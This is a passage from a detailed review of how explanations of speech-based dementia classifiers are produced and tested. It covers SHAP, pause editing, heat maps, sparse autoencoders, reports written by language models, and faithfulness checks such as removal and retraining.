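A classifier that called everyone healthy would be right 59% of the time. Marking pauses in the transcripts changed the text models' AUC by between −0.001 and +0.009, less than the AUC typically varied between divisions of the data, and Whisper-medium, a speech model, remained clearly ahead. These results only weakly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that pauses are particularly informative, which they based on their view that pause marks brought the text models level with the speech models.

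To interpret Whisper-medium, the team used SHAP to find the five embedding dimensions that contributed most to each class. They used linear regression to predict each of these dimensions from acoustic and word measures, and reported the statistically significant predictors. The dimensions for healthy speakers were higher in people with clearer voices and lower in people whose unvoiced segments varied more in length. The dimensions for Alzheimer's disease were higher in older people and in people with more jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in the pitch and loudness of the voice.

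Only one of these measures, the variation in unvoiced segments, even roughly resembles a pause measure. The analysis didn't show that pauses are as important to Whisper-medium as the team's discussion suggests. But it could easily have missed their importance, because the model produces 1,024 dimensions and many small contributions from the other dimensions could add up to a large effect.

A statistically significant relationship can also be tiny. With 1,189 recordings, a simple correlation of 0.06 is significant at the usual 5% level, yet it accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation in a dimension. Li and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, which requires stronger evidence, but a weak relationship can still pass. It is also uncertain whether each relationship is positive or negative, because many of the measures overlap.

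A dimension may correlate strongly with a speech feature but help the classifier for a different reason. For example, it could rise with both pauses and tape noise, and be useful only because of the noise. Li and colleagues' analysis would justify telling a clinician that some influential parts of the model are related to voice irregularity across the group, but not telling a patient that an irregular voice or a habit of pausing had raised their score.

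### Editing the pauses

The most direct way to find out whether a pause affects the score is to change the pause and run the classifier again. Zhu, Tran and colleagues did this with WavBERT in *Towards Interpretability of Speech Pause in Dementia Detection Using Adversarial Learning* (2021). WavBERT transcribes speech with wav2vec and classifies the transcript with BERT. It estimates the length of each pause from the blank markers in wav2vec's output and marks pauses in the transcript with punctuation. The simplest version marks only long pauses, with full stops. Other versions add commas for short pauses, and one also uses semicolons for medium ones. The team edited these marks rather than the audio.

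For each of the 71 test speakers in ADReSSo, the software tried every way of adding one pause between two words, deleting one, or changing the length of one by swapping its mark. It kept the edit that most reduced the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis, then repeated the process for up to 20 edits. The first edit alone reduced average accuracy from 82–83% to 70–72%, a difference of about eight speakers. Because the software chose the most damaging edit each time, this drop is a worst case for WavBERT rather than the typical effect of changing one pause.

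The changes were mostly in the expected direction. The table shows how often, across ten training runs, each edit was the most damaging first choice in the version with only full stops.

| Edit | Healthy speakers | Speakers with Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a long pause | 357 | 90 |
| Deleting a long pause | 3 | 242 |

Adding a long pause was almost always the best way to make a healthy speaker look impaired to the classifier. Deleting one was usually the best way to make a patient look healthy, but in 90 cases adding one worked better. It would therefore be wrong to explain this classifier by saying that more pauses always raise the score.

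Pauses between "is" and another verb, as in "mother is [pause] washing dishes", were especially influential. In the training data, long pauses in this position appeared only in transcripts of people with Alzheimer's disease. Some influential edits were less meaningful. The software often selected pauses beside speech recognition errors such as "othing tote", and after several edits it also selected pauses beside the interviewer's words "tell me". In those places, the score may depend on the recogniser or the interviewer as much as on the patient.

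Zhu and colleagues suggest that the position of a pause matters more than its length, because the software added and deleted pauses more often than it swapped them for longer or shorter ones. The difference may partly reflect the number of options, since the software could add a pause between almost any two words but could change the length only of existing ones.

Using punctuation to mark pauses creates another difficulty, because BERT learned from ordinary text, where a full stop ends a sentence. The full stop in "Mother is. Washing dishes" adds a pause but also makes the text ungrammatical, which may have changed the score. The researchers could test this by retraining WavBERT with new pause symbols that have no other meaning and repeating the edits.

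Newer experiments that edit pauses to test a dementia classifier are hard to find. In related work, Pu and Zhang hid the pause marks in transcripts and had a language model predict them. The model was less accurate on transcripts of people with Alzheimer's disease, which suggests that their pauses are harder to predict from the surrounding words. But this is a difference between groups of speakers, and it doesn't show how a pause changes a patient's score.

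For Whisper or HuBERT, researchers would have to edit the audio. They could shorten a pause by cutting part of it, or lengthen it by repeating background sound from the same recording, since perfect digital silence might affect the score for other reasons. If the model accepts only 30 seconds, lengthening a pause by three seconds cuts three seconds of speech from the end. A fair test would therefore include a version that loses the same speech but keeps the original pause.

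With such an edit, a developer could report, for example, that shortening the silence at 14 seconds from four seconds to one lowered a patient's score from 0.70 to 0.55. The clinician could listen to both versions and check whether the original silence was really the patient pausing. Shortening two pauses together might change the score by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

### Heat maps and attention weights

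A heat map colours each part of a recording by its influence on the score. It is often laid over a spectrogram, which plots time horizontally and frequency vertically. Many heat maps use gradients, which measure how much the score would change if the energy at one time and frequency changed slightly.

*Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) compared six explainability methods on a HuBERT classifier. The recordings came from 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy people in Colombia, and the classifier was right about 81% of the time. Another classifier trained only on the heat maps was 78–89% accurate, depending on the method, compared with 82% for one trained on the original spectrograms.

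The heat maps therefore contained information that distinguished the groups. Some of it may have come from the HuBERT classifier's decision, because each map depends on that decision and may change with it. Different methods also highlighted different parts of the same recording. Mancini and colleagues concluded that the maps were hard for people to interpret, but they based this on their own inspection and did not test the maps with clinicians.

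Heat maps can miss pauses. Some methods multiply the gradient by the energy at each point, or compare the recording with complete silence. Both assign almost no importance to a silent stretch because it has almost no energy. A four-second pause could therefore appear blank on the map even if it raised the score more than any word did.

Grouping the map into familiar units would make it easier to understand. As *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* points out, linking a patch of a spectrogram to something audible is much harder than seeing a tumour on an X-ray. *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (2024) combined the values within each speech sound and found that the resulting maps were more faithful than the originals, though this result may not carry over from detecting artificial voices to dementia.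 A clinical version could give one value to each word and each pause, so that a doctor could follow the values in the transcript.

Attention weights are easier to obtain because the model already calculates them. Many classifiers replace the plain average over time with a weighted average, in which each moment has an attention weight and the weights add up to 1. *Multi-modal data analysis for early detection of alzheimer's disease and related dementias* describes a dementia classifier for hour-long recordings of neuropsychological tests. The classifier separates the examiner's speech, the participant's speech and the pauses, and gives more weight to the most informative segments. A clinician could listen to those segments first.

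As with the branch weights in Li and Wu's model, however, a large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. For example, a simple classifier might give one silence a weight of 0.6 and one word a weight of 0.1. If the silence's embedding has a value of 0.2 for the score and the word's has a value of 4, the silence adds 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to the log-odds and the word adds 0.1 × 4 = 0.40, more than three times as much. The silence's embedding may also contain information from surrounding words, because earlier layers have mixed information from different moments.

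Li and Wu also conclude from their model's attention over time that the model was highly sensitive to jitter and shimmer, which they connect to the brain circuits that control the voice. Attention can show which moments the model weighted most heavily, but those moments also differ in loudness, pitch and wording. To isolate the effect of jitter, the researchers would have to change it while keeping everything else the same.

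Doctors may still find attention maps convincing. Shankar and colleagues list a study of Alzheimer's speech in which medical professionals rated explanations that combined attention maps with text based on published research. They gave the explanations 3.96 out of 5 for interpretability and 3.70 for clinical utility. We can't tell from these ratings how useful the maps were alone, and the ratings measure plausibility to clinicians rather than faithfulness to how the model produced its score. An attention map can reasonably guide a clinician to part of the recording, but the clinician shouldn't treat the highlighted moment as the cause of the score.

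### Sparse autoencoders

One number in an embedding may respond to pitch, breath noise and silence together. To separate these properties, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of entries from a learned dictionary. Training penalises the network for reconstructing the embedding poorly and for using many entries at once. Researchers hope each entry will then match one recognisable property.

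*From Black Box to Biomarker* (Plantinga, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Parkinson's disease, is the nearest clinical example. Parkinson's primarily affects movement and can make speech quiet, breathy and indistinct, so the study's results may not apply to dementia, where difficulty finding words is probably more important. The recordings came from 208 patients and 52 healthy people in Quebec. They described the Cookie Theft picture in French or English, a task that is at least familiar from dementia research.

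The team trained a classifier on embeddings from Whisper Small, using attention to combine them over time. Its F1 score was 81% on 32 test speakers, half of them patients. They then added a sparse autoencoder with a 64-entry dictionary. Replacing the combined embedding with the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered the F1 score by less than two points, so the dictionary preserved nearly all the information the classifier used. The table shows the entries that most closely matched named properties.

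| Property | Correlation with entry | Entry's correlation with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral flux (how much the sound changes from moment to moment) | 0.85 | −0.94 |
| Spectral flatness (how noise-like the sound is) | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Harmonic-to-noise ratio (how clear the voice is) | −0.68 | 0.79 |
| Language, French or English | 0.74 | −0.24 |

The classifier's attention fell mostly on stretches with little energy, which were either silent or weakly spoken. The strongest correlation between any entry and any pause measure was only 0.41. Plantinga and colleagues conclude that the prediction depends largely on the sound quality in the quiet stretches. The length and number of pauses seem to have mattered less, so a clinician who looked only at the attention weights might overestimate how much the classifier relied on pauses.

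Pauses may have had more influence than those correlations suggest. The team weighted spectral flux by the classifier's attention, so it mainly describes the quiet stretches. Because complete silence has almost no flux, the measure may partly reflect how silent those stretches were. The team also compared entries with predictions but did not report what happened when they switched an entry off. A classifier trained directly on named voice measures had an F1 score of only 66%, so Whisper was probably using information that those measures missed.

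There seems to be no comparable study of a dementia classifier yet. The closest work on the speech models themselves is *AudioSAE*, in which Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of HuBERT and Whisper using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. When the team repeated the training from a different random start, more than half of the autoencoders' entries reappeared. An explanation based on one of the others could disappear if developers retrained the autoencoder. Entries from HuBERT also did not match those from Whisper, so developers would have to interpret each speech model separately.

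Aparin and colleagues also found entries related to Whisper's tendency to detect speech where there is none. Adjusting these entries while the model was running cut false detections by 70%, with little increase in word error rate. Researchers could try the same approach on a dementia classifier by looking for an entry that varies with pause length, changing only that entry and recording the new score. Such an entry may not exist. If one did, and changing it lowered a patient's score, a developer could tell the clinician that this part of the model had raised the score and that it usually responds to long pauses. The clinician would still need to listen to the recording to check whether the patient had made long pauses.

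## Explanations written by language models

SHAP shares, embedding dimensions and heat maps all need interpreting, so some developers have a large language model write the explanation in ordinary sentences. Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* that SHAP can show that a word influenced a score but not why the word might reflect a cognitive problem. Shankar and colleagues add that medical device rules in Europe and the US increasingly call for transparency.

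Prose can also combine related measures and put a number in context. In the logistic regression example, pauses added 0.80 to the speaker's log-odds and speech rate added 0.48. A fair summary would be, "Slow, halting speech raised the score, with pauses taking up 30% of the recording compared with 20% for the average speaker in the model's data." The calculation supports all of this, but neither the model nor SHAP would support adding "because the patient had trouble finding words".

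If a classifier uses only a few named measures, developers could explain its score with a fixed template instead of a language model, which would prevent added claims. A language model is more useful for summarising dozens of word scores, but that task also leaves more room for added claims.

### Turning word scores into a report

Haghbin and colleagues wrote reports for SpeechCARE, the PREPARE competition entry that combines sound, transcript and age. Each of these three branches produces its own scores for healthy, MCI and Alzheimer's disease. A small gating network then gives the branches weights that add up to 1:

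total = (sound weight × sound score) + (text weight × text score) + (age weight × age score)

The system calculates this total for each class and converts the totals into probabilities. The weights vary from patient to patient. On the 412 test speakers, Zolnoori and colleagues found that sound and words were about equally informative.

| Inputs | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender and education | 0.72 | 55.7% |
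| Sound | 0.85 | 68.2% |
| Transcript | 0.85 | 68.9% |
| Sound and transcript | 0.87 | 70.5% |
| Sound, transcript and age | 0.87 | 72.1% |

Zolnoori and colleagues suggest using the gating weights to see how much the system relies on each branch. But, as with attention weights, a branch with a large weight may contribute little if its score is small.

Haghbin and colleagues calculate SHAP values for the transcript to explain the prediction. The text network splits some words into pieces, so the software combines their values into one value per word. LLaMA 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then writes a report from the results in four stages.

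| Stage | Main input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SHAP value of each word | what the influential words suggest about language and thinking |
| 2 | separate measures of speech and language, with definitions | what the measures suggest |
| 3 | results of stages 1 and 2 | one combined interpretation |
| 4 | result of stage 3 | short report on the four most informative areas |

The prompts cover six areas: vocabulary, sentence structure, disfluency and repetition, coherence, spatial reasoning and executive function. At every stage, LLaMA also receives the transcript and SpeechCARE's prediction, which is the conclusion its report should support.

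The second stage adds separate measures, including pauses and speech rate, that SpeechCARE doesn't use. Its sound branch may detect pauses by other means, but none of the four stages tests whether it does. A report that mentions long pauses may therefore describe the patient correctly but give the wrong reason for the score.

In the second stage, LLaMA must also determine whether a value is unusual. The prompts include reference ranges where the team had them, but the example in the paper helps little. It gives a range of 0 to 1 for the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words), which only covers the lowest and highest values the ratio can take. Interpreting a ratio of 0.6 would require scores from healthy people of a similar age on the same task, in recordings of the same length.

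In one published example, a healthy speaker used the words "curtains" and "apron", and the report cited them as evidence of a rich vocabulary. In another, a speaker with Alzheimer's disease said "something" and "what's he getting down?", which the report interpreted as difficulty finding words and unclear references. Both interpretations are reasonable, but SHAP showed only that these words moved the prediction. "Curtains" might have moved it simply because healthy speakers in the training data mentioned the curtains more often.

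### What the physicians reviewed

Haghbin and colleagues had two primary care physicians independently review reports on 70 English speakers, without showing them the prediction, the diagnosis or each other's ratings. However, a report that lists impairments in vocabulary and coherence makes the prediction fairly obvious.

The physicians agreed on 98% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.85, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on nearly 90% of cases, which happens when almost all the verdicts are the same. The kappa therefore depends on a handful of reports. The meaning of the 98% is also unclear. Haghbin and colleagues first present it as agreement between the physicians, but in the next paragraph describe agreement between the physicians and the reports. These are different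 measures, because two physicians could agree that a report was poor.

The more serious limitation is that all 70 cases came from people whom SpeechCARE had classified correctly. At an accuracy of 72.1%, it would have misclassified about 115 of the 412 test speakers, and the physicians saw no reports on them. Clinicians most need a good explanation when the score is wrong. LLaMA might have written equally convincing reports for these errors, because its prompt would have included the wrong prediction and it could have selected evidence to support it.

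The reports also leave out the sound branch, which Haghbin and colleagues plan to explain in future work. This is a large gap because sound alone was almost as accurate as the transcript. Recording problems could also affect the score through the sound branch. Two experts on the SpeechCARE team listened to 5% of the PREPARE recordings and rated 62% of them severely noisy. If noise levels differed between the healthy and impaired groups, the sound branch could learn to use that difference, and a report about the patient's words would not reveal it.

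In another version of SpeechCARE, Zolnoori and colleagues replaced the multilingual HuBERT with Whisper. The system performed about as well as before, but its gating network gave the transcript and age little or no weight. A report based only on the transcript would have explained almost nothing about this version's scores and could have been badly misleading.

Five other clinicians, three in primary care and two neurologists, tried the interface while thinking aloud. They gave it 82 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on ease of use, and said the summaries could help them evaluate patients. The result is encouraging about the interface, but it comes from only five people, and usability ratings don't measure whether the system gives the right reasons for its scores.

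### Training one model to classify and explain

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*, trained a single model to do both jobs. They started from Kimi-Audio, a language model with seven billion parameters that accepts sound directly. After the network has processed the recording and the instructions, a simple classifier uses its final internal state to calculate the probability of each class. The same network then writes an explanation. Training reduces the sum of two errors:

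total error = classification error + explanation error

The shared network might lead the explanation to draw on the same information as the score, but the design doesn't guarantee this. The classifier doesn't use the written explanation, and the training rewards explanations for resembling the examples, whether or not they describe what produced the score.

The team tested the model on three sets of recordings. The first combines ADReSS and ADReSSo and has 330 English speakers. The second, NCMMSC-AD, has 175 Mandarin speakers performing several tasks. The third, PUTH-AD, is a new dataset from two Beijing hospitals in which 166 people each completed four tasks. Its labels come from scores on two short cognitive tests, one of them the MoCA, rather than from a full diagnosis. The table compares the model with a text-only language model given automatic transcripts.

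| Recordings | Classes | Accuracy, Kimi-Audio | AUC, Kimi-Audio | Accuracy, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSS and ADReSSo | 2 | 89.3% | 0.921 | 80.2% |
| NCMMSC-AD | 3 | 85.7% | 0.943 | 76.3% |
| PUTH-AD, animal naming | 3 | 55.3% | 0.675 | 45.3% |
| PUTH-AD, family dinner picture | 3 | 50.7% | 0.673 | 46.1% |
| PUTH-AD, Cookie Theft picture | 3 | 55.3% | 0.681 | 53.4% |
| PUTH-AD, talking about oneself | 3 | 63.8% | 0.770 | 53.4% |

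Kimi-Audio was more accurate in every row, which suggests that sound added useful information. But the text-only system used a different language model, Qwen3-8B, which may explain some of the difference. The PUTH-AD results are much weaker than the others and, with only 52 test speakers, imprecise. For the family dinner picture, the 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 61%.

Learning to write explanations may have helped the model classify. Its average accuracy was 62.2% when it was trained only to classify and 66.6% when it was also trained to explain, with more than half of the gain coming from the English recordings. Cui and colleagues suggest that the explanations directed the model towards relevant features of speech. The benefit seems to depend on the base model, since the same procedure raised the average accuracy of SALMONN, another speech model, only from 60.0% to 60.2%. Better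 classification would not in itself make the explanations faithful.

NCMMSC-AD poses a particular problem for explanations about timing because the dataset's creators removed the pauses from the recordings. Kimi-Audio's advantage over text on this dataset therefore can't come from long pauses. An explanation could also call a patient's speech fluent only because the silences had been cut, and a clinician who checked this against the edited recording would find it correct.

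### Explanations written to fit a known answer

Cui and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write all 1,393 example explanations for training the model. For each recording, they gave Gemini the audio, a description of the task, a list of speech problems common in Alzheimer's disease and the person's label. They then asked why the person "is classified as" healthy, MCI or Alzheimer's disease. Gemini first wrote a detailed analysis and then condensed it to two or three main points.

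The prompt included the label, so Gemini only had to find evidence for it. Almost any recording contains some evidence for either label. A healthy person might pause twice, repeat a word and say "that thing", and a person with dementia might name most of the things in the picture correctly. Gemini might have written an equally fluent explanation if the team had given it the wrong label. The team could test this by swapping some labels and asking neurologists to compare the explanations.

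Gemini also performed poorly when it was not given the label. With two examples from each class, it classified 63.7% of the English speakers correctly but only 39.2% of the NCMMSC-AD recordings, where guessing would get about a third right. The features cited in its explanations may well have been present in the recordings, but there is little reason to think it could use them to tell the groups apart.

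In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026) checked such explanations using recordings from a study of early-onset Alzheimer's disease with more than 300 participants. They gave a newer version of Gemini each transcript with its correct label and told it to justify the label without naming it. A classifier given these explanations separated healthy from impaired people perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. A classifier built on the same base model had an AUC of 0.944 without explanations and 0.913 with explanations that the model had written itself.

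Wang and colleagues take the perfect result as a sign that Gemini's explanations were consistent with the labels. It also means that the wording of the explanations revealed the labels. An explanation may look like strong evidence for a diagnosis because the model had been given the diagnosis when it wrote the explanation, and a clinic would not have a diagnosis to give it for a new patient.

Wang and colleagues withheld the audio from Gemini to protect privacy, but their prompt still asked for acoustic evidence and told Gemini to write "no clear acoustic cue" if it found none. They suspect that some of Gemini's statements about how the speech sounded were unreliable as a result. They warn against treating such explanations as faithful without further validation.

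### What the neurologists' ratings measure

Cui and colleagues asked five neurologists to rate explanations of 327 Mandarin recordings from the two Chinese datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. The neurologists rated clinical relevance, meaning whether an explanation identified speech features associated with cognitive decline, and evidence faithfulness, meaning whether the recording supported the explanation's statements. They could play each recording and read its transcript.

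| Writer | Clinical relevance | Evidence faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, with the label | 4.56 | 4.70 |
| Kimi-Audio, without the label | 4.36 | 4.71 |

These ratings are high, and the neurologists checked the explanations against the recordings, which is a strength of the study. However, only one neurologist rated each recording, so we don't know how closely a second would have agreed. By subtraction, 119 of the 327 recordings appear to come from NCMMSC-AD, and the neurologists could not have heard the original pauses in those recordings.

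"Evidence faithfulness" here means that an explanation agrees with the recording, not that it gives the model's actual reasons. In one animal-naming test, the explanation cited the patient's repetition of "tiger" and "lion". A neurologist can confirm the repetition by listening, but can't hear whether it raised the score. The classifier may have responded to the patient's voice or the number of animals named. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead switched off parts of several audio-language models, including Kimi-Audio, to find out what controlled their decisions (*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*).

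The explanations also received high ratings even though many of the predictions were wrong. The model's average accuracy on these datasets implies that it misclassified roughly a third of the 327 recordings. Even if every explanation of a correct prediction had received the maximum relevance score of 5, the explanations of wrong predictions would have averaged about 3.

Cui and colleagues found that explanations of correct predictions received higher relevance ratings than explanations of errors, but they report no such difference for evidence faithfulness. They suggest that a weak explanation could prompt a clinician to look more closely at the prediction, and two of the incorrect predictions they published show how this might work.

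In one case, a person in the dementia group described the Cookie Theft picture as a grandmother handing a pot to her son. The model classified the speaker as healthy, giving as a reason that the description identified the main people and actions. A reader who knows the picture would recognize that it shows no such scene.

In the second, a healthy retired person talked about reading, exercise and walks in the park. The model predicted MCI, and its explanation cited "unnatural pauses", repetition and informal phrases such as "that's it". A clinician could replay the recording to check for the pauses, and might reasonably dismiss the rest as ordinary conversation.

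Wang and colleagues found a related pattern in ADReSS. Their model's predictions were most often correct when its explanations mentioned repeated words or self-correction and, among the common kinds of evidence, least often correct when they mentioned the story's coherence. A clinician might therefore give less weight to a vague remark about coherence than to a repetition that is easy to find in the transcript.

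We can't yet tell how useful relevance ratings would be as a warning that a prediction is wrong. The neurologists did not see the correct labels, but each screen showed Gemini's explanation above Kimi-Audio's, and Gemini had written its explanation to support the correct label. When the two explanations disagreed, a neurologist could guess that Kimi-Audio was wrong and give its explanation a low rating. Clinicians would not have a second explanation to compare. A fair test would show Kimi-Audio's explanation alone and report how many wrong predictions and how many correct ones received low ratings.

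### Adding evidence from published research

*NeuroXVocal* (Ntampakis, Diamantaras and colleagues, 2025) combines a classifier with explanations based on published research. The classifier uses 47 acoustic measures, including speech and pause ratios, along with embeddings of the audio and the transcript. It correctly classified 68 of the 71 ADReSSo test speakers (95.8%).

To write an explanation, the software combines the predicted class, the patient's measures and the transcript into a search query. It compares the query with sentences from ten research papers and retrieves the five closest passages. The language model FLAN-T5-XL then writes the explanation from the query and the passages. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model draw on relevant research and depend less on what it learned in training.

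The retrieved research can support a general statement, such as that people with Alzheimer's disease tend to pause for longer, but not the claim that pauses raised this patient's score. The query gives the language model the patient's measures but no attributions, which would show how much each measure affected the prediction. Because the query also includes the predicted class, a wrong prediction could lead the software to retrieve research that appears to support the error.

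Medical experts rated the explanations for 20 people, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease, by answering ten questions. The table gives the average answers to seven of the questions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Does it identify appropriate signs of disease? | 3.98 |
| Does it justify the diagnosis clearly? | 3.96 |
| Is it useful for diagnosis? | 3.70 |
| Does it match medical knowledge? | 3.63 |
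| Does it give you confidence? | 3.63 |
| Would other experts agree with it? | 3.56 |
| Could it mislead? | 2.38 |

Ntampakis and colleagues describe the last result as a minimal risk of misinterpretation, but the average is closer to the middle of the scale than to the safe end (1 meant "not misleading" and 5 meant "highly misleading"). The experts came from the team of Magda Tsolaki, one of the paper's authors, and may have been more favourable than outsiders. The researchers told the conference's reviewers that the experts also knew each person's status before reading the explanation. The ratings therefore measure how well the explanations justified an answer the experts already had.

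The same problem affects *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (Xu, Kadambi and colleagues, 2026). Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated transcripts of the Cookie Theft task from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) on seven aspects of language and thinking, such as whether the speaker mentioned the most important parts of the picture and used pronouns clearly. The transcripts included marks for silent pauses. Claude had to support each rating with quotations, and a separate classifier used the seven ratings to identify dementia, with 85% accuracy on ADReSS.

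This design ties the explanation more closely to the score, because the classifier uses the ratings that Claude explains. A clinician could see that unclear pronouns received a 3 and read the quoted examples. The reasons for the rating are still uncertain, since Claude may have been influenced by parts of the transcript it didn't quote. Eight speech-language pathologists reviewed Claude's output for ten transcripts and rated their agreement with it at 3.99 out of 5 on average, but they too had the diagnosis, as well as the person's MMSE score.

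One reviewer of the NeuroXVocal paper asked how much more often clinicians reach the right diagnosis with the explanations than without them. Ntampakis and colleagues replied that they had been invited to deploy the system for further validation with patients, but they gave no figures on diagnosis.

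## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation can match what clinicians know about dementia and still give the wrong reason for a score. Reviewers can test an explanation by altering the model or its input and seeing how the score and the explanation change. Few studies have done this. Of the 13 speech studies that Shankar and colleagues reviewed, three measured whether feature rankings stayed the same across subsets of the data, and only one measured faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation reflects the way the model produced its score.

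The table lists the main tests in a sensible order. No standard sets the pass marks, so these are suggestions.

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Remove or change the named features | the score moves clearly more than when the reviewer removes as many random features |
| Retrain the model ten times | each named feature keeps its direction and stays in the top three in at least nine runs |
| Apply a second explanation method | both methods agree on the direction of each named feature and on at least two of the top three |
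| Randomise the model's weights | the new explanation is no more like the old one than two unrelated explanations would be |
| Train a classifier on silence alone | it does no better than always guessing the commonest diagnosis |
| Repeat with recordings from another source | the named features keep their direction |

### Removing the named features

If pauses really were the main reason for a high score, giving the model an average pause value should lower it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a standard measure of this effect, called comprehensiveness:

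comprehensiveness = score with all features − score without the named features

The result can be misleading if the reviewer removes overlapping features one at a time. In the earlier three-feature example, the patient scored 0.64, and the SHAP shares were 0.16 for pause proportion, 0.11 for speech rate and 0.07 for pronoun share.

| Removed | New score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Pause proportion | 0.52 | 0.12 |
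| Speech rate | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Pronoun share | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Pause proportion and speech rate | 0.35 | 0.29 |

SHAP ranks speech rate above pronoun share, but removing the features one at a time reverses the order. Without speech rate, the model can still get much of the same information from pause proportion, so the score falls only slightly. Removing both timing measures together shows how much slow speech contributed to the score. Reviewers should therefore remove related features as a group.

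In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) ran removal tests on three dementia classifiers that use BERT to process ADReSS transcripts. Two were ordinary classifiers, and the third put the transcript into a sentence with a blank for the diagnosis, which BERT filled in. The researchers ranked the words with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients as the input changes step by step from a neutral baseline to the real transcript. They then masked the words ranked as most supportive of a dementia prediction and measured how far the predicted probability of dementia fell. In a reverse test, they restored masked words and measured how far it rose. The table gives the results for the top 20% of words, in percentage points.

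| Classifier | Accuracy | Fall after masking | Rise after restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 82.9% | 0.6 | −3.5 |
| Ordinary | 80.8% | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| Ordinary, with the extra sentence | 80.8% | 4.3 | 7.9 |

The most accurate classifier had the least faithful explanations. Restoring the words that its explanations marked as evidence of dementia lowered its confidence that the speaker had dementia. Those words included "reach", "something" and "cookies", which mostly reflect the picture and ordinary conversation. "Uh" counted against dementia on average, the opposite of what a clinician would expect.

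Removal can also mislead, because a transcript with half its words masked is unlike anything in the model's training data, and the score may change for that reason alone. Comparing the result with random removal helps control for this. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) instead used remove-and-retrain, a test that deletes the highlighted parts of the sound and trains a new classifier on the rest. But a new classifier trained without pauses could rely on speech rate and lose little accuracy, even if the original had relied heavily on pauses.

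### Retraining and comparing the rankings

Two training runs can produce equally accurate models with different explanations, because neural networks start from random weights and training often involves other random choices. Shankar and colleagues report that the three studies that tested the stability of explanations found correlations of 0.65 to 0.82. Those studies compared models trained on different parts of the same dataset. When a dataset is divided into five parts, as is common, any two training sets share three-quarters of their people, so explanations would probably differ more if the developers recruited new speakers.

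The next table shows what a correlation in this range could mean for one patient. It ranks ten invented features by their effect on the patient's score in the original model and in two retrained versions.

| Feature | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause proportion | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Speech rate | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Pronoun share | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Filler rate | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Vocabulary range | 5 | 2 | 9 |
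| Repetition | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Pitch variation | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Loudness variation | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Sentence length | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Word length | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6D ÷ (n³ − n), where n is the number of features and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. D is 42 for both versions, so both have a correlation of 0.75 with the original. But a doctor using version B would still read that pauses, slow speech and pronouns mattered most, while a doctor using version A would read that pronouns, vocabulary and fillers did. Developers should therefore report both the correlation and how often the top three features change.

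The two measures can also disagree. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared repeated training runs of models that predict how goods are transported. For ensembles of decision trees, the average correlation across all 47 features was only 0.76 to 0.79, because unimportant features changed rank between runs. The top five features were much more stable. Their average overlap, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.76 to 0.80. For a neural network, the overlap was 0.38, equivalent to sharing two or three of the five.

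Explanations that highlight parts of a recording seem even less stable. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained wav2vec 2.0 nine times on each of three tasks: identifying the speaker, the speaker's gender and a spoken command. Every version was at least 99% accurate on average. The team then compared the most influential 20% of the input between pairs of versions, where chance would give an overlap of 20%. The overlap was below 50% for most tasks with Integrated Gradients, the most reliable method, and barely above chance with LIME.

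Agreement was much higher when the team altered whole words and the task was to recognise a command. Shen and colleagues suggest that commands depend on a few words, while clues to a speaker's identity are spread throughout the recording. Signs of dementia are probably spread out too, so a heat map of a patient's recording may change considerably after retraining. Altering whole words and pauses could help, but we can't infer from the study's word-level result how stable explanations of pauses would be.

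### Comparing two explanation methods

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also applied a version of SHAP to the fill-in-the-blank classifier. Of the 20 words that Integrated Gradients had ranked as most influential in either direction, only 11 had the same direction under SHAP, when chance alone would give about 10. The rank correlation was 0.36. Some of this disagreement may come from retraining, because the SHAP results covered one training run and the Integrated Gradients results were averaged over five.

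When two attribution methods disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a certain small set of reasonable requirements, which makes some disagreement unavoidable. Methods can also agree and still be unfaithful to the model, because they may share a bad assumption, such as the same unsuitable background sample. If the methods disagree on whether pauses raised or lowered a patient's score, the developer should leave pauses out of the explanation until a removal test settles the question.

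### Randomising the model's weights

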